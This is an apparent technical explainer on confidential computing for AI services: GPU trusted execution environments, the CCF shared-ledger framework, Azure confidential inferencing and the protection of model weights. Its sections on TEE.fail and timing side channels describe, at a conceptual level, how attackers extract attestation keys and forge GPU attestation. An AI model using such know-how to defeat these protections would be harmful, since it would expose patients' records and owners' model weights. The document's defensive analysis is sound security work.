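Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale*, posted on November 17, 2026, announces a technology preview on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA describes as a single confidential domain. The design encrypts the links between GPUs and those between GPUs and CPUs. Azure's demonstration uses only one node with four GPUs, splits a 397-billion-parameter model across them and sends it a request. Before the model loads, a verifier on the machine checks signed measurements of the platform's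 firmware, the tenant's operating-system kernel and each GPU.

Customers get a bare-metal machine that they control down to the host operating system. The trusted computing base includes the host operating system but excludes the cloud operator. Microsoft warns that the hardware alone doesn't keep out authorised applications or the tenant's own administrators. If an AI company rents the rack, its users therefore still depend on how the company configures the software. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) describes extending the protection to full racks as a continuing collaboration.

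An industry standard called TDISP would remove the detour through ordinary memory in step 5 above. It lets a confidential virtual machine attest a device and then give it direct access to protected memory. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reports a demonstration in November 2026 that reached 400 gigabits per second. The demonstration used Azure's own networking hardware, so it shows that the method works at high speed but doesn't measure its speed with GPUs.

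### What timing reveals

Encrypting traffic doesn't hide its timing. In *Telekine* (2020), Hunt, Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker could classify the images a neural network was processing just by timing the programs that ran on the GPU. A GPU TEE like Graviton's wouldn't prevent this, because the host sees when each program starts and finishes, and Graviton's threat model excludes side channels. They proposed sending commands to the GPU on a schedule that doesn't depend on the data.

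ITX gets much of this benefit from its compiler. Vaswani and colleagues say the host can see how long a whole batch takes but not each layer, because traffic with the host occurs at fixed intervals. The chip also avoids caches and speculative execution, two common sources of timing leaks in ordinary processors. They infer the protection against leaks from the design, and their experiments measured performance, not leakage.

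### TEE.fail

Graviton's threat model included an attacker who could listen in on the server's memory bus, but assumed that the CPU's encryption would keep TEE data safe. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that this encryption does not keep TEE data safe on current servers. They had disclosed the attack in October 2025.

The attacker needs physical access to a server, control of its system software and a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

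The underlying weakness is deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. An observer can therefore draw conclusions from repetitions. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces TEE.fail and two earlier physical attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, to the use of deterministic encryption. Older SGX chips for personal computers used stronger encryption, but it covered at most 512 MB of memory, and Intel switched to the deterministic method to protect up to a terabyte.

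An attacker's main target is an attestation key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can run a program unprotected on any computer and sign a report stating that it runs in a TEE. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a recent AMD defence against such attacks.

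They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running workloads outside any TEE. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, so they didn't need to break into a GPU. Normally the driver inside the CPU TEE ensures that the attested GPU is the one doing the work, and a remote customer relies on the CPU's attestation to confirm that the driver is genuine. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the GPU's report proves only that a suitable GPU exists somewhere, and the hospital would send its key to an unprotected machine.

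ITX should resist this forgery, because its attestation doesn't involve the CPU. It also encrypts traffic with the host using a unique number for every block, so identical data don't produce identical ciphertext. But nobody seems to have tested it against a physical attack of this kind, and the prototype's separate root of trust would be an obvious target. It's also unclear whether such an attack would work on the Vera Rubin racks, because Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel and AMD processors and the racks use NVIDIA's own.

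### The chipmakers' replies and the guarded data centre

Neither CPU maker plans to fix TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the same of Intel's products and lists the Xeon 6 family among the affected platforms. Azure's TDISP demonstration uses Xeon 6 processors, so main memory remains vulnerable even when the link to a device is protected. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption on current processors. Software could work around the repetition in the ciphertext, but The Hacker News (2025) says this would probably be expensive. It reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research.

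The chipmakers' argument is reasonable for cloud customers, because an intruder in a guarded data centre would have to open a particular server and attach equipment to it without anyone noticing. The argument fails for services that accept machines from anywhere. Chuang and colleagues attacked several such blockchain systems, which anyone can join with a home computer that presents a valid attestation report.

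It is also incomplete for a cloud, because an attacker can extract an Intel key from a server bought elsewhere. VC3's second signature guarded against this in 2015. Chuang and colleagues report that, since their disclosure, TEE deployments have been moving toward similar checks, either verifying the machine's location or accepting only processors on a known list.

With such a check, the attack requires an insider or someone who gets past the guards. That's a large improvement, but the hospital must again trust the operator, at least for physical security. Customers who distrust the operator or fear subpoenas gain little from the check.

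Guards also can't stop attacks that need only software. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated SEV-SNP's integrity protection, and a flaw, found by Google, that let malicious microcode pass AMD's checks and load. The prompt-stealing attack by Hornetz and colleagues likewise works from the host's software.

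## Deployed services: shared ledgers, confidential inference and model weights

Attestation lets a hospital verify which code a machine is running. But a service that runs for years gets new versions and new machines, so the hospital also needs to know who can change the code. If the cloud operator alone can approve an update, it can approve one that copies out the patient records, and the key service will treat that update like any other approved version.

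Developers use the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software from Costa's team, to build services that several organisations share, such as a common account book for a group of banks. Microsoft's 2023 paper on CCF describes three roles. Operators, typically a cloud provider, run the machines but have no access to the data. Members are the organisations that own the service, and they vote on changes. Users send requests.

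Each machine, or node, runs the application inside a TEE. The paper's version used Intel SGX, with experimental support for AMD's SEV-SNP. One node, the primary, handles all changes to data, and the others hold copies as backups.

### One transfer between two banks

Suppose a customer moves $100 from an account at one member bank to an account at another.

1. The customer's software opens an encrypted connection that ends inside a node's TEE. It checks the service's certificate, whose private key only attested nodes hold.
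2. The primary checks that the customer may make the transfer, carries it out and appends the changes to the ledger. It encrypts private data before they leave the TEE.
3. The primary replies immediately with a transaction number, although the transfer isn't final yet.
4. The primary copies the new entries to the backups. Every so often it also signs a digest of the whole ledger and appends the signature as an entry.
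5. The transfer is committed, meaning final, once a majority of nodes hold a signature entry that comes after it.
6. The customer can now request a receipt, which proves to anyone, even offline, that the transfer is in the ledger.

The digest is the root of a Merkle tree. CCF hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left, so a change to any entry changes the root. A receipt contains the root's signature and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root from one entry. For a ledger with a million entries, about 20 neighbouring hashes are needed.

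The early reply in step 3 is a compromise. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues trace it to early SGX enclaves, which had only 128 MB of memory and couldn't hold many unsent replies (*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, 2024). If the primary crashes before step 5, the transfer can be lost even though the customer has received a reply. A shop should therefore wait for the commit before handing over the goods.

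A CCF service with $n$ nodes survives $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ crashes, so five nodes survive two. Systems that allow for dishonest nodes often need two-thirds of all nodes to behave correctly. CCF needs only a majority because it relies on the TEE to keep nodes honest, and that assumption fails if an attacker breaks the TEE.

The operator still controls the disks and could restore an old copy of the ledger after a crash. CCF therefore never lets a crashed node resume from its disk. The node must rejoin under a new identity and catch up from the others. If most nodes fail at once, the members can restart the service from a surviving copy by combining their shares of a recovery key, but the latest transactions may be lost. The restarted service has a new certificate, so users can tell that it was restarted.

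### One code update

Now suppose the banks want to fix a bug in the application.

1. A member submits a signed proposal to allow the hash of the new version.
2. The members review the proposal and sign their ballots. A program called the constitution counts them, and by default a proposal passes with the votes of more than half the members.
3. CCF adds the hash to a public list of allowed versions.
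4. The operator starts new nodes running that version. The service checks each node's attestation report against the list before giving it any keys.
5. The members vote to admit the new nodes and remove the old ones. This change is final only when a majority of the old group and a majority of the new group have recorded it.

The operator can start and stop machines but can't choose what they run. Proposals and ballots stay on the ledger unencrypted, so an auditor can check later who approved each version.

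A member can still be outvoted. If three of five hospitals approve a program that leaks records, CCF will run it, and the other two cannot stop it. The constitution can give some members a veto, which a hospital with especially sensitive records would be wise to request before joining.

### Speed, failures and six bugs

Microsoft tested CCF on Azure with a simple application that stores and retrieves 20-character messages. The table lists requests per second on five nodes.

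| Application language | Writes with SGX | Writes without SGX | Reads with SGX | Reads without SGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 64,800 | 118,000 | 881,000 | 1,240,000 |
| JavaScript | 15,700 | 33,700 | 90,700 | 219,000 |

Reads are much faster than writes because any node can answer them, while every write goes through the primary. SGX cuts write speed roughly in half. The test messages are tiny and the application does almost nothing with them, so a real banking service would be slower.

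In a separate test, the researchers killed the primary of a three-node service. Writes stopped until the remaining nodes elected a new primary, while reads from a backup continued and sped up. The test software then prepared a replacement node, two of the three members voted for it, and the service regained its full fault tolerance without shutting down.

The 2023 paper assumes that the code inside the TEE is correct. That is a big assumption, because the system had grown to 63,000 lines of C++ by the time Howard and colleagues examined its consensus protocol, which keeps the nodes' ledgers in agreement. The protocol was based on Raft, a widely used design, but the team had changed it so much that they considered it unproven.

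Howard and colleagues wrote an exact specification in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and used software to search its possible states for violations. They also compared logs from the real program with the specification, which showed where the code behaved differently. They found six serious bugs. Five threatened safety, for example by letting a node discard committed transactions, and one could leave the service permanently stuck.

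One of the safety bugs was in how CCF counted votes for a new primary while the set of nodes was changing. Suppose a service is moving from nodes A, B and C to nodes C, D and E. A new primary should need two votes from each group. CCF pooled the groups and accepted any three of the five nodes, so C, D and E could elect one primary. If A and B hadn't yet received the change, they could elect another with two of the original three votes. A service with two primaries can end up with two conflicting histories. Finding this bug took 48 hours of searching on a 128-core machine. It had caused no harm because operators happened to replace nodes one at a time.

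The first fix for another bug passed every test and was merged, but it introduced a new safety problem that the researchers found only months later. Howard and colleagues attribute the lack of an incident to chance. They fixed all six bugs before any affected users, and the checks now run automatically when the code changes. The results are good evidence that the protocol is correct, but not a proof, because the researchers had to limit the number of states they searched. The checks also don't cover customers' applications or the chips they run on.

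### Products built on CCF

Azure Confidential Ledger is a generally available service for storing records that nobody should be able to alter unnoticed. SQL Server, for example, can keep digests there to protect a database's integrity. Microsoft is retiring another Azure service, Managed CCF, and recommends that customers use Confidential Ledger instead, since it can also run simple applications. A consortium that wants to write its own constitution can still run the open-source version of CCF.

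Azure Confidential Clean Rooms let organisations analyse their combined data without showing one another the raw records. Microsoft first previewed them in 2024 and announced a preview of a fully managed version in June 2026. Several hospitals could use it to study disease patterns across their patients. They would agree on a database query, and each would release its key only to an attested machine running the expected code. CCF manages the membership, checks that the right parties have approved the query and keeps the audit trail. The preview runs only database queries. Microsoft lists machine-learning training and inference as future work, so the managed service does not yet support the joint training that the Cambridge group demonstrated in 2016.

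Microsoft's Signing Transparency, generally available since June 2026, is an append-only, tamper-evident public ledger of the code and policies a service has run. When Microsoft signs a new version of a participating service, the ledger records it and issues a receipt. The security company IOActive reviewed the ledger's code between April and June 2025. Its report, *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency* (2025), lists one medium-risk problem, which Microsoft fixed during the review, and three minor suggestions. The review didn't cover the hardware.

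### One prompt through confidential inferencing

In September 2024 Microsoft announced a preview of confidential inferencing, in which customers send prompts to a model that Microsoft hosts. Russinovich (2024), in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, describes how the service protects prompts even from Microsoft. The first model offered was Whisper, a speech recognition model, so a typical prompt might be a doctor's dictated note about a patient.

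1. The doctor's software requests a public key from a key management service that itself runs in a TEE. It also receives evidence that this service created the key and will release the private half only under the current key release policy.
2. The software checks the evidence and encrypts the recording. It uses Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that the internet standards body IETF published in IETF's *Oblivious HTTP* (2024). The request can pass through a relay outside Azure, which sees the doctor's network address but can't read the recording. Azure then sees only the relay's address.
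3. Azure's front ends and load balancers check that the customer has an account and choose a machine. They handle only the encrypted recording.
4. The recording reaches a gateway inside a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. If the gateway doesn't have the private key yet, it obtains an attestation token from Azure's attestation service and presents it to the key management service.
5. The key management service compares the token with the policy, which specifies the disk image and the containers that may run. It also requires receipts showing that both are on the transparency ledger. If everything matches, it encrypts the private key so that only this machine can open it.
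6. The gateway decrypts the recording and passes it to Whisper, then encrypts the transcript and returns it. The service discards the recording.

The recording is encrypted separately from the connection that carries it, and any approved machine with the private key can process it. A direct encrypted connection from the doctor to the TEE would be simpler, but Azure's load balancers need to read part of each request to distribute work, so the connection has to end at the load balancers.

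Updates work differently from those in CCF. Microsoft can't ask thousands of customers to vote on an urgent security fix, so it can change the code at any time, provided it first records the new version on the ledger. All customers get the same code, so Microsoft can't quietly give one hospital a malicious version. But if an update leaks data, it will expose the recordings sent before an auditor notices.

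### What the doctor still takes on trust

Auditors can't read all the code. Russinovich says that some OpenAI models use proprietary inference code and that the ledger may not include its source. Customers then depend on the sandbox, which makes the file system read-only and lets the container communicate only through the gateway. This blocks the obvious ways to leak a recording, but the doctor can't check what the code does within those limits.

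The size of each reply is visible to the billing system. For a transcript, the size roughly indicates how much the doctor said. Malicious inference code could also leak information a little at a time by varying the length of its replies, and encryption wouldn't hide the variation.

Language models also keep intermediate results in a cache to avoid repeating work. If different customers share a cache, a faster reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Russinovich acknowledges that billing and caching have side effects, says auditors can review the code responsible, and describes research into the risks as ongoing.

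According to Microsoft's documentation for Signing Transparency, a malicious operator could restart the ledger from an earlier point after a failure and drop the later entries. Customers can detect this if they keep their old receipts and check that the restarted ledger still includes them. Few doctors will do this, so independent auditors have to. The same documentation lists search identifiers for four services, including Azure's attestation service and its key store, but not for confidential inferencing. That service may use a separate ledger, which an auditor would have to find first.

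Two years after its announcement, the service is still in preview, according to Russinovich's slides from June 2026. Microsoft's product overview from the same month names only Whisper. Microsoft warned at launch that confidential transcription would be slower than the ordinary service. A likely obstacle for larger models is that they need several GPUs, and Microsoft's 2026 update on confidential computing still described multi-GPU support as future work. The rack-scale preview that followed in November is a step towards it.

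Customers can already rent confidential GPU machines and run other models on them, but then they must secure the rest of the service themselves. Microsoft cautions that gateways, logs and caches may be outside the TEE.

### Releasing model weights to an attested machine

Microsoft's stated goals for confidential inferencing concern prompts and users. Model weights, the numbers set during training, also need protection, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and without paying its fees. The risk grows when an AI company rents machines from a cloud operator or installs its model in a customer's data centre. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes keeping a proprietary model confidential on outside infrastructure as a critical challenge.

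The solution resembles how the hospital releases its data key. The owner uploads the encrypted weights and puts the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, with a key release policy attached. The module releases the key to a confidential virtual machine that presents a token from Azure's attestation service that satisfies the policy. The token covers only the virtual machine, so software inside the machine has to check the GPU. The owner should therefore approve only software that loads the weights after the GPU has passed this check.

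Far fewer people can steal a model when it runs in a TEE. Anyone who controls an ordinary host can copy the weights from memory, but a TEE forces the thief to defeat the chip's protections, get a malicious program approved or find a flaw in an approved one. In a joint post with NVIDIA and the data-protection company Protopia AI, Microsoft makes a similar case for running proprietary models on shared cloud machines. All three companies sell parts of the system they describe, and the post reports no attempt to steal weights from that system.

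### How weights can still leak

An insider at the AI company who can change the key release policy may not need to attack the TEE. They can approve a program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, and the security module will give that program the key. A transparency ledger would expose the change, but perhaps too late, because a single run of the program can leak an entire model permanently, whereas a bad update to a transcription service leaks only the recordings made while it runs. Changes to the policy for weights should therefore require advance approval from several people, as in CCF, so that no single employee can release the key.

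Flaws in approved code are harder to rule out. An inference server processes untrusted requests in the same TEE that holds the weights. If an attacker sends a request that exploits a bug and takes control of the server, they can read the weights in plaintext, and attestation will still report the approved version.

Limiting what can leave the machine helps protect the weights. In his 2026 slides, Russinovich proposes a "Virtual Data Diode", in which an attested hypervisor outside the service's virtual machine enforces a network policy, so that data can't escape even if the service is compromised. An inference service can't close every channel because it has to send replies, but a strict limit on traffic would slow a thief. At one megabyte per second, copying 397 GB of weights would take more than four and a half days, which gives the owner time to notice.

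A forged attestation report, like those produced with TEE.fail, would also make the security module release the key, and the attacker would need to succeed only once. An owner who distrusts the operator should therefore also control physical access to the machines.

A competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour without obtaining the weights, by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. A TEE can't prevent this, because the service is meant to give paying customers those answers. Protecting users' privacy can make such copying harder to detect, since a provider that can't read prompts or identify individual users has less evidence. The provider can still limit how much each customer account sends and run filters inside the TEE. Azure's design already allows for filters that screen prompts and replies for harmful content, and a similar filter could look for signs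 of systematic copying. But to detect copying spread over thousands of prompts, the filter would have to retain some information about earlier ones, which conflicts with the promise to discard them.
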